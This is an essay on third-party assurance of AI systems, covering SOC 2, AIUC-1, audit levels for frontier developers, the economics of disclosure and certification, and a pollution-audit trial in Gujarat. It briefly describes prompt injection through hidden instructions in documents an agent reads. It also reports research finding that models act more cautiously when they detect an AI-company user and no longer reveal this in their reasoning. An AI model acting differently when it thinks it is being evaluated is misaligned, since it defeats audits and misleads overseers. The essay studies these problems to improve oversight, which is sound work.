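SOC 2 was not designed for software that makes decisions. A supplier can restrict access to its servers perfectly and still run an agent on them that sends patients to the wrong clinic. The AICPA wants to narrow this gap with its October 2026 draft of new criteria, which adds "points of focus" on subjects including AI governance, monitoring of models, manipulation through prompts, poisoned data and automated decisions. Under the present criteria, points of focus help an auditor apply a criterion, but the auditor need not test each one. If that stays the same, two reports under the new criteria could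 differ a good deal in how closely they examine AI.

The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though suppliers could adopt them early. For the next year or so, a buyer should assume that a SOC 2 report does not cover the behaviour of an AI agent unless the report shows otherwise.

The quality of SOC 2 work also varies. The AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help the accountants who review one another's firms find risks in these engagements, the Journal of Accountancy reports. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, thinks that auditors who promise clients a "fast and easy" report have damaged its credibility. (Some certificates have failed outright, as later events showed.)

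### AIUC-1 and the insurance behind it

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, in 2025. Agents take actions, such as sending messages or changing records, as well as producing text. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover dangers that ordinary security reports leave out, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

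An accredited audit firm examines policies and records every year, and AIUC tests the agent itself every quarter. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the British certifier's role as auditing operational controls. Schellman, the first firm accredited to do these audits, says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* describes an AIUC-1 certificate as covering "a specific AI system or product". Such a certificate is more relevant to a purchase than one for a whole company, but easier to misread. KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to achieve the certification, but the certificate applied to one platform, aIQ Capture, which had gone through more than 900 tests. It gives a client no information about the firm's other AI tools. The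 number of tests means little without the results and some idea of how hard the tests were.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly retests. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the offering is still a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, calls it a promising step, but she has a commercial interest in its success.

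Combining accountants with AIUC's testers makes sense, because accountants are good at examining records and the testers can examine behaviour. Retesting every quarter also clearly improves on an annual certificate, but it still leaves up to three months in which the supplier can change the model, the instructions or the tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key condition fails.

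AIUC also sells insurance for certified agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies crash-test Toyota's cars and that AI agents need something similar. The comparison is fair up to a point, since car insurers in the United States jointly fund an institute that runs crash tests and publishes the ratings. But that institute does not sell certificates to carmakers, whereas AIUC writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the policy.

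Zeltser considers this the most serious question about AIUC-1 and compares it to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated and inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if they certified bad agents. Their argument has some merit, since rating agencies did not have to pay when a bond failed. But an insurer loses money only on harm its policies cover, and only up to their limits. If an agent gives thousands of people poor advice and nobody files a claim, the insurer has no losses to alert it to the problem.

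A smaller problem is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The supplier chooses the auditor and decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. A certificate can therefore be accurate but describe a simpler product than the one on sale.

### A buyer with three documents

Suppose a hospital group is considering an AI agent that reads referral letters, opens patient records, books appointments and writes to patients. The supplier built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The supplier offers the group its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its latest SOC 2 Type 2 report and the developer's system card for the model.

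From these the hospital can learn that the supplier has an organised process for managing AI risk, that an accountant tested its security controls over some months, and that the developer tested the underlying model for various dangers. All of this is useful, and a supplier that could produce none of it would be a worrying choice. Several questions about the agent remain:

- Do the documents cover this product? The certificate may apply to one division, the SOC 2 report to an older service, and the system card to a model version the supplier no longer uses.
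- How often does the agent book the wrong patient, or mark an urgent referral as routine? None of the three would normally contain that figure.
- Could a referral letter with hidden instructions make the agent reveal another patient's record? The system card may report how well the bare model resists such attacks, but the answer also depends on the tools and permissions the supplier has added.
- What can the agent do without a person's approval, and can staff stop it and undo its actions?
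- Who checks the agent again when the developer replaces the model or the supplier rewrites its instructions?
- Did anyone other than the developer verify the system card?
- Who pays if a patient comes to harm?

The SOC 2 report can also mislead because auditors may leave out the controls of companies the supplier depends on, as long as the report says so. If it leaves out the model developer's controls, the auditor's opinion covers the supplier's own systems but not the developer's, where patient data goes for processing. The report may also list controls that the customer must operate, so a hospital that doesn't read it could be responsible for safeguards it doesn't know about.

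An AIUC-1 certificate would help with hidden instructions and retesting. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also advises them to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He suggests looking closely at the tests behind the safety and society controls, some of which a supplier can satisfy with documents alone.

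The hospital would still not know the agent's error rate on its own letters and patients. The cheapest way to measure it is probably a trial in which the agent proposes bookings and staff compare them with their own. A certificate can't replace this trial, because no outside auditor has seen the hospital's work.

The hospital cannot run a similar trial to check whether the system card is accurate; somebody would have to examine the developer.

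### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels for audits of that kind. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because harm can also come from a model that only staff use or from the theft of its weights. Depending on the level, the auditors might need access to staff, the model's internals, training processes, minutes of decisions, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. The four levels show outsiders how much the auditors had to rely on the company's own claims.

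AAL-1 is a time-limited audit that mainly supports conclusions about a particular system. The auditors see some non-public information but depend heavily on what the company gives them, so a company that lied consistently could probably mislead them. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best.

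At AAL-2 the auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. They are therefore more likely to notice when a record contradicts what a manager told them, though they could still miss a careful deception. Brundage and colleagues think the most advanced developers should aim to reach this level soon.

At AAL-3, auditors would take still less for granted and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. This should make it much harder to hide a serious problem, though auditors could not rule out that one had been hidden. Nobody can yet carry out such an audit, for both technical and organisational reasons.

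Audits at AAL-4 would be continuous, and auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. To be sure that a company had no secret model, for example, they would have to account for its computing power, not just read its list of models. Rival governments might want this level of assurance before relying on each other's promises. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible today, and Brundage and colleagues ask the leading companies to run early pilots of AAL-3 first and AAL-4 later.

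These levels measure how much of a company the auditor could examine, while limited and reasonable assurance describe the strength of the auditor's opinion. A buyer would want to know both, because an accountant could give a positive opinion that a company ran every test on its list while knowing little about the rest of the company.

If AAL-1 is the best that anyone does now, then the most thorough outside assessments of frontier AI are at the lowest level, which seems a fair description. It also means that the recommendation for most developers amounts to doing what the best already do. The paper has many contributors, who do not all endorse every claim. Some work for organisations that test or insure AI, including METR, UL Solutions and AIUC, and the paper recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI. This interest is a reason to want someone else to decide who has reached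 each level, though not to reject the levels themselves.

### How much to ask of outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, holding that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal work and governance but cannot replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. Brundage and colleagues do not propose to abolish internal safety teams, but they disagree with the forum about who decides when outsiders come in. In the forum's account, developers engage assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative, and a limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. The developer's own tests would usually establish how far away the model is, so an error in those tests could also lead the developer to forgo the fuller outside assessment that might have found it.

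The forum also lists supplying extra expertise or staff as one of three functions of outside assessment, alongside confirming the developer's work and testing the model with the assessor's own methods. A biologist who designs a test for a developer may greatly improve the result, but that work is still part of the developer's assessment. A developer that mentions "external experts" in a system card should therefore make clear which function they served.

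The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American civil liberties group, distinguishes an assessment's independence from its specificity and advises matching both to the assessment's purpose. A company's own engineers have no independence, but they can run a narrow test that leads directly to a repair. A broad inquiry may not establish whether a particular product is fit for use, even if a fully independent group conducts it. Asking for more independence is therefore a poor remedy when nobody has run the test the buyer needs.

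In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, so an employer could presumably comply fully without making applicants any better off.

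A stronger institution, such as the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues call for, might prevent some of this. It would be a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after large accounting scandals to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards.

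A 2026 proposal would instead create an industry standards body modelled on financial self-regulation. American securities brokers belong to a private organisation, funded largely by its members, that writes rules for them, examines them and fines them. AI developers have the money and technical knowledge to build something similar, and could probably do it faster than a legislature. But the people writing the rules would work for, or depend on, the companies that have to follow them. In finance, a federal regulator oversees the brokers' organisation and approves most of its rules. The United States has no federal AI regulator to do this, so the scheme would depend on the same kind of trust that companies ask for under the White House accord.

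### Whether auditors can keep up

All of these schemes need assessors. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that the lack of technical standards made the results hard to compare. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small and precariously funded.

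A year later, Krywko reported in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understands. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that a million files would be as useless to them as none.

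This standard is demanding, perhaps too demanding. Financial auditors manage without matching a bank's staff role for role, by sampling and bringing in specialists. Chiodo's point is more persuasive for the hardest parts of the work, because an auditor who has never trained a large model may not know which question would expose a flaw in how a developer trained one.

A model may also behave differently when an auditor is using it. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, so they do not discredit existing tests. But they have become harder to detect, because newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised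 the user, as older ones sometimes did. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use does not let auditors anticipate new problems.

Automation could relieve some of the shortage. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate procedures wherever they can and suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to hand over. Auditors would then have much less to read, but they would need grounds for trusting the AI's summaries and might prefer not to use an AI supplied by the company under audit.

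The shortage is also uneven. Many firms can check a management system or security controls, because they have done similar work for decades, but very few can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. As demand for AI assurance grows and Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028, audits of management systems and security controls will be the easiest to supply.

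## What economic theory says about self-published claims

Because so few assessors can examine a frontier developer, it matters how much a developer can prove through its own publications. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, usually by modeling a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer. Their models are far simpler than real markets, but they identify conditions under which a reader can trust an interested party. AI reporting fails to meet several of these conditions.

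### When silence counts as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the most optimistic result, using boxes of apples as an example. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and that the seller knows how many. The seller can say as little as they like but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

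If all sellers stay silent about their quality, buyers treat each as average, so the best seller gains by publishing. That lowers the average quality of those still silent, which gives the next best a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If this worked for AI, an insurer could treat a missing test result as a failed test, and disclosure laws would be unnecessary.

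Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misreport them. He acknowledged that the model needs the strong assumption that the buyer can verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know".

AI reporting falls short of these assumptions in three ways. First, many of the claims are hard to check. Grossman's example of an uncheckable claim is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", and a rating of "very low" risk is closer to that than to a count of apples. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) finds that reproducibility failures are concentrated among the claims with the greatest consequences. Second, the developer may not know the truth, because its tests can miss a danger. Third, readers cannot tell whether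 the published results are complete.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to take in only some of the facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a developer runs 60 tests and puts the best 40 in its system card. A reader can correct for this only if they know that the developer ran 60.

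*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a similar situation. A sender commits to one public test, then may run more in private and publish only the helpful results. If readers know the sender can run at most five more, it can run five uninformative tests and publish all the results to prove that it has hidden nothing. If readers don't know the limit, the sender can't prove this, and their suspicion can leave the sender worse off than if it could have promised to run no more tests.

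The suspicion that a supplier has hidden a bad result matters more when a good result could still change the buyer's decision. Suppose a hospital will reject a system if the chance that it is good is below one third, buy it with restrictions if the chance is between one third and two thirds, and buy it without restrictions above that. If a public test puts the chance at one half, the supplier has a reason to run a decisive test privately and publish it only if it goes well, because a good result would remove the restrictions. If the public test puts the chance at three quarters, the supplier has no such reason, because the hospital would already buy without restrictions.

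Dai and colleagues had drug companies in mind. They cite a count of 4,209 clinical trials whose results legally had to be reported within a year, of which about 41% met the deadline. An AI developer can repeat most tests far more cheaply than a drug company can repeat a trial, so readers know even less about how many it ran. The EU Code's demand for all relevant test results comes closest to Milgrom's assumption, but the AI Office would still have to notice any that were missing.

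### Costs and ignorance

Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose systems' values to buyers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing costs the developer 10. If every developer below some value *T* stays silent, buyers will pay the average of that group, *T*/2. A developer at *T* does equally well either way, so *T* − 10 = *T*/2, which makes *T* 20. The bottom fifth therefore stays silent, and at a cost of 25 the bottom half would. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, notes Verrecchia's later finding that firms withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. A developer therefore loses less by leaving out a vague test than a precise one.

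*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists security and trade secrets among the interests that people weigh against transparency, but adds that companies already produce much of the relevant information for internal use. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that a company can often disclose a lot without helping its competitors. For example, if Amazon had a perfect model for picking engineers, it might not want Google to see how the model worked, but it could safely describe the data, sources and labels. Security and trade secrets are good reasons to withhold the details of a working attack, but poor reasons to withhold error rates or a description of how staff ran the tests.

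Safety warnings have a cost of their own, which Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models. A laboratory finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would defend against it, for example by fixing vulnerable software. But a rival may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead, and speed up its own research. The laboratory issues the warning only if

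*b* − *xK* > *k*

where *b* is its gain from the better defences and any reward for reporting, *x* is the chance that the warning makes the rival speed up, *K* is the laboratory's loss if that happens, and *k* is the cost of preparing the report. An advanced laboratory has a bigger lead to lose, so its *K* is larger. With *b* at 10 and *x* at one half, a laboratory with a *K* of 4 warns whenever the report costs less than 8, while one with a *K* of 8 warns only when it costs less than 6.

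Advanced laboratories therefore stay silent about dangers more often, so readers cannot assume that a silent laboratory found nothing. Rewards for reporting produce more warnings, but over some range they also make the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Ding's model is not based on data, and he acknowledges that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release plans.

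Firms may withhold information even when disclosing it is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers can withhold bad news even when competitors could not exploit it, as with earnings forecasts, because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Similarly, if an AI developer publishes no test for sabotage, readers cannot tell whether it ran one and disliked the result or never ran one. This also gives developers a reason not to test, since a company that never runs a test has no bad result to hide.

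The evidence is more consistent with these models than with full unravelling. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on voluntary nutrition labels, which good products tend to carry and bad ones often omit. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that AI companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. The gap could reflect bad news, high costs or a lack of testing, and readers usually cannot tell which.

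### What an unverifiable statement can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if nobody can check it and the speaker loses nothing when it is false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener partly want the same thing. In effect, the speaker reveals only a range that contains the truth, and the statement becomes more informative as their interests get closer.

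Suppose risk runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a regulator wants safeguards that match it. The developer wants safeguards suited to a risk 10 points lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer with a risk of 40 would report 30. The regulator would learn to add 10, and the developer would then report 20. The regulator therefore cannot trust exact figures, but the developer can still credibly report whether the risk is low or high.

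Let "low" cover everything from 0 to *T*, and "high" everything above it. The regulator responds to each word by planning for the middle of its range, which is *T*/2 for "low" and (*T* + 100)/2 for "high". A developer whose risk is exactly *T* must be indifferent between the words, so the level it wants, *T* − 10, must lie halfway between the two responses:

*T* − 10 = *T*/2 + 25

This gives a *T* of 70. "Low risk" then covers 70% of the scale, and a regulator who hears it should plan for a risk of 35. If the developer wanted safeguards for a risk 25 points lower than the true risk, *T* would be 100. Developers would then call every system low-risk, so the regulator would learn nothing from the label.

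If a developer is asked to give a number instead of calling a risk "low", readers may learn nothing more unless someone can check the number. Bringing the developer's interests closer to the public's would help more. The two already partly overlap, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too, but they diverge when the developer is under pressure to release before a competitor.

Employees can report a lie in a published risk assessment, and later tests can expose one, so these assessments are not purely cheap talk. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, added a second channel in which misreporting is costly, and found that the outcome approaches pure cheap talk as that cost shrinks. A $1 million fine may be small enough to have this effect when a company has billions of dollars at stake in a release.

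### Why a paid certifier may reveal little

An honest certifier can make claims verifiable, but it may earn more by revealing very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that learn a seller's quality and decide what to tell buyers. In some markets, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

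A simplified case shows why. Suppose the systems are again worth 0 to 100, and the certifier publishes exact grades for a fee. The fee works like Verrecchia's disclosure cost, so developers whose systems are worth less than twice the fee don't buy a grade. The most profitable fee is 25, which half the developers pay, so the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per developer in the market.

Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every developer who pays. Buyers value a certified system at the average, 50. If they also assume the worst of any developer without a certificate, every developer will pay just under 50 to avoid that suspicion. The certifier earns almost four times as much without lying or taking a bribe, but buyers learn nothing from the certificate. If some systems did buyers more harm than good, the certifier might have to set a minimal standard that excluded enough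 of them to keep the certificate worth having.

Real certifiers often behave somewhat like this. *Coarse Grades* notes that Underwriters Laboratory, which tests products for safety, gives pass/fail labels and typically keeps the exact results confidential. The voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a low-energy standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the energy-use figures. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is more like Energy Star.

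Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Frontier AI has few qualified assessors, so competition is a weak remedy for now. It also depends on buyers knowing what each certificate means. If they cannot tell a strict audit from a "fast and easy" one, developers have an incentive to choose the easy one. A certificate can even attract less trustworthy applicants. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites Edelman's 2009 finding that websites with a TRUSTe privacy certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

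Certification can improve products as well as describe them. In the model in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), sellers choose the quality of their products and a certifier gives them a reason to raise it, though quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

Economists also disagree about whether it is a problem for sellers to pay for their own certification. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors may come to favour the clients who pay them, even unconsciously, and suggest funding audits through insurers, a regulator-run pool or an industry levy. They acknowledge that evidence on how well these alternatives work is limited. But Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, find that seller-paid certification can make a market more transparent, because buyers think worse of a seller who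 has no certificate. When buyers commission the checks, they can't infer anything about a seller from a missing certificate.

A regulator could combine the two ideas by making developers responsible for obtaining a certificate but paying the auditor from a common fund.

### How far a statement should move a reader

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, so a reader starts by assuming a 10% chance that any given system is dangerous. This rate and those that follow are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

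Developers say "low risk" about 95% of safe systems and 90% of dangerous ones. They need not be lying about the dangerous ones, because their tests may have missed the problem. The statement then accompanies 855 of the 900 safe systems and 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. Among the systems with that statement, the share that is dangerous is

90 / (855 + 90) = 9.5%

A reader who started at 10% has learned almost nothing, because developers say nearly the same thing either way.

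An outside reviewer clears 90% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones. That makes 810 safe and 30 dangerous systems with a clean report, and the chance of danger falls to

30 / (810 + 30) = 3.6%

This reviewer misses three in ten dangerous systems and raises false alarms about one in ten safe ones. Its report is still informative because the reviewer is three times as likely to clear a safe system as a dangerous one.

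Now suppose developers suppress half of the adverse findings and those systems appear with clean reports. The reviewer made adverse findings about 90 safe and 70 dangerous systems, so another 45 safe and 35 dangerous systems now look clean:

(30 + 35) / (810 + 45 + 30 + 35) = 65 / 920 = 7.1%

| What the reader sees | Safe systems | Dangerous systems | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 900 | 100 | 10% |
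| Developer says "low risk" | 855 | 90 | 9.5% |
| Clean report from the reviewer | 810 | 30 | 3.6% |
| Clean report when developers suppress half the adverse findings | 855 | 65 | 7.1% |

Suppression removes more than half of the benefit of the review, although the reviewer did exactly the same work.

### Predictions that experiments can test

A developer's admission against its own interest should persuade readers more than a reassurance does. In the example, developers do not say "low risk" about 55 systems, 10 of which are dangerous. If they admit a higher risk for those systems, a reader who sees the admission should raise the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 18% (10/55). A reassurance lowers the estimate by only half a percentage point.

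Some alarming statements, however, can serve the developer's interest. A warning that a model can find serious software flaws also advertises the model, and Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation of Anthropic's April warning "fear-based marketing". An admission that a safeguard failed has much less promotional value, so it deserves more weight.

Penalties for false statements should make reassurance more credible if they deter mostly false claims. Suppose penalties halved the number of dangerous systems that developers call low-risk, from 90 to 45. The chance that a system called low-risk is actually dangerous would then fall from 9.5% to 5%. If cautious lawyers also halved the number of safe systems described as low-risk, that chance would return to 9.5%.

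*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models companies that risk a lawsuit if they fail to disclose unfavourable information. These companies publish less of their good news, because investors find their silence more reassuring. The model suggests that stricter law can be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is proprietary.

For claims that nobody can verify, Grossman proposed a warranty instead, under which the seller pays if something observable goes wrong. A hospital could ask its supplier to pay each time the agent books an appointment for the wrong patient, and a supplier with a poor agent would be reluctant to agree. Warranties don't work for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage.

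A developer's control over publication should lower the credibility of an outside review, as the rise from 3.6% to 7.1% shows. How much credibility is lost depends on whether readers can tell that a report is missing. Suppose readers know that every system was reviewed, and the developer can block a report but cannot make an adverse one look clean. Clean reports would then keep their full value, and a missing report would imply a 44% chance of danger, the same as an adverse one.

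If only half the systems were reviewed, readers did not know which half, and developers blocked every adverse report, 580 systems would have no report. Of these, 500 would be unreviewed, 50 of them dangerous, and 80 would have blocked reports, 35 of them dangerous. A reader would then put the chance that a system with no report was dangerous at only 85/580, or about 15%. A public notice at the start of every review would show readers which systems had been reviewed, so developers could not hide blocked reports among the unreviewed systems.

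## Experiments and surveys on auditors and readers

The theory predicts that auditors will be lenient with clients who choose and pay them, and that careful readers will treat missing information as a bad sign. Economists have tested the first prediction in factory audits in India and the second in a laboratory game. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested whether certificates and labels change how people treat AI products. The evidence on auditors is the strongest, although it comes from an industry with little in common with AI.

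### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. A plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reports the results to the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper, since audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to work as an auditor.

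The price of an audit suggested that something was wrong. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported. (A buyer who knows what a serious evaluation of an AI system costs could apply the same test to a cheap one.)

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try out a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

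1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
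4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit and put 73% of them in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Auditors had evidently been inventing figures that would pass without looking too good.

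The pattern held for water and air pollutants together. The first three rows of the table below follow from the researchers' estimates. The last row is true passes divided by reported passes, assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings the auditor reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
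| Gap, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Chance that a reported pass was a true one | 66% | 92% |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. For airborne particles, auditors under the new system still reported 39% of readings in the band just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so reporting did not change just because more honest firms had moved into the new system. A buyer who judges an auditor by its reputation or its staff's qualifications could easily miss this difference, because the firm's honesty depended on who had hired it and whether anyone would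 check.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). The drop was almost entirely in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also inflate the average effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

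Penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants changed their behaviour in response to honest audits. When the regulator found a plant slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. When a plant was more than ten times over the limit, it did so in over 70%.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so we don't know how much each one contributed. Accuracy pay came a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it started. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also had their own effect, since audit firms that had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system too.

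The researchers think the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. Without random assignment, an auditor could still get more work by being known as lenient. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, the auditor would have a reason to skip it. A regulator that copied only the central fund, for example, would be relying on a reform the trial did not test.

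### How much of this applies to AI

Back-checks work for sulphur dioxide because two engineers who use the same method at the same chimney should get similar numbers. Reviewers can check some claims in an AI risk assessment the same way, such as a model's refusal rate on a fixed list of requests. But they can't back-check a rating of "very low" like this, and paying auditors to agree with a second reviewer might only teach them to guess what that reviewer will think. The Gujarat method therefore suits the test results in a system card much better than the overall judgement in a risk report.

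Random assignment also needs a supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to join than the researchers could use. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so there would be few to assign at random. An AI auditor may also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where getting to know a client is costly, as in financial auditing.

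They also consider whether a market with only a few auditors needs such reforms at all, since each firm would have a valuable reputation to protect. They accept that this helps, but read recent American history as showing that even very concentrated markets do not keep reporting reliable without oversight. The credit rating agencies are the obvious case. (How developers choose and pay their evaluators comes up again with access and confidentiality.)

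Two features of the trial limit its conclusions. It lasted two years, and the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. Also, about 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a typical year under either system, and the researchers found signs that under the old system these included especially dirty plants. Better auditing doesn't solve this problem unless somebody notices the missing reports.

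### Whether people treat silence as bad news

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument with a simple game. A sender had private information and could disclose it or say nothing. A receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had disclosed. If the argument held, receivers would assume the worst of a silent sender, and almost every sender would disclose.

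Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. On average, they predicted quite accurately how receivers would respond to silence, and those who expected a lenient response withheld more. Many receivers were too lenient, acting as though the withheld information was better than it usually was, unless they got repeated feedback about their mistakes.

A little arithmetic shows how much damage lenient readers can do. Suppose again that systems are worth 0 to 100 and that disclosure is free. A fraction *n* of buyers assume that a silent developer is average, and so worth 50, while the rest work out correctly that everyone below some value *T* is silent and expect *T*/2. A developer at *T* gains nothing either way if

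*T* = 50*n* + (1 − *n*) × *T*/2

which gives *T* = 100*n*/(1 + *n*). If no buyers are credulous, every developer discloses. If a quarter of them are, the bottom fifth stays silent, the same share as when publishing cost 10. If half are credulous, the bottom third does.

The game used abstract information, so it does not measure how credulous readers of system cards are. Its result about feedback is still worrying for AI, because some readers of risk assessments get little feedback. A hospital buys a scheduling agent once every few years and may never learn what a supplier left out. An official who reads about catastrophic risks would get feedback only if a catastrophe happened. The AI Office is better placed than either, because it sees reports from many developers and can compare them with later incidents.

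### Certificates for AI products

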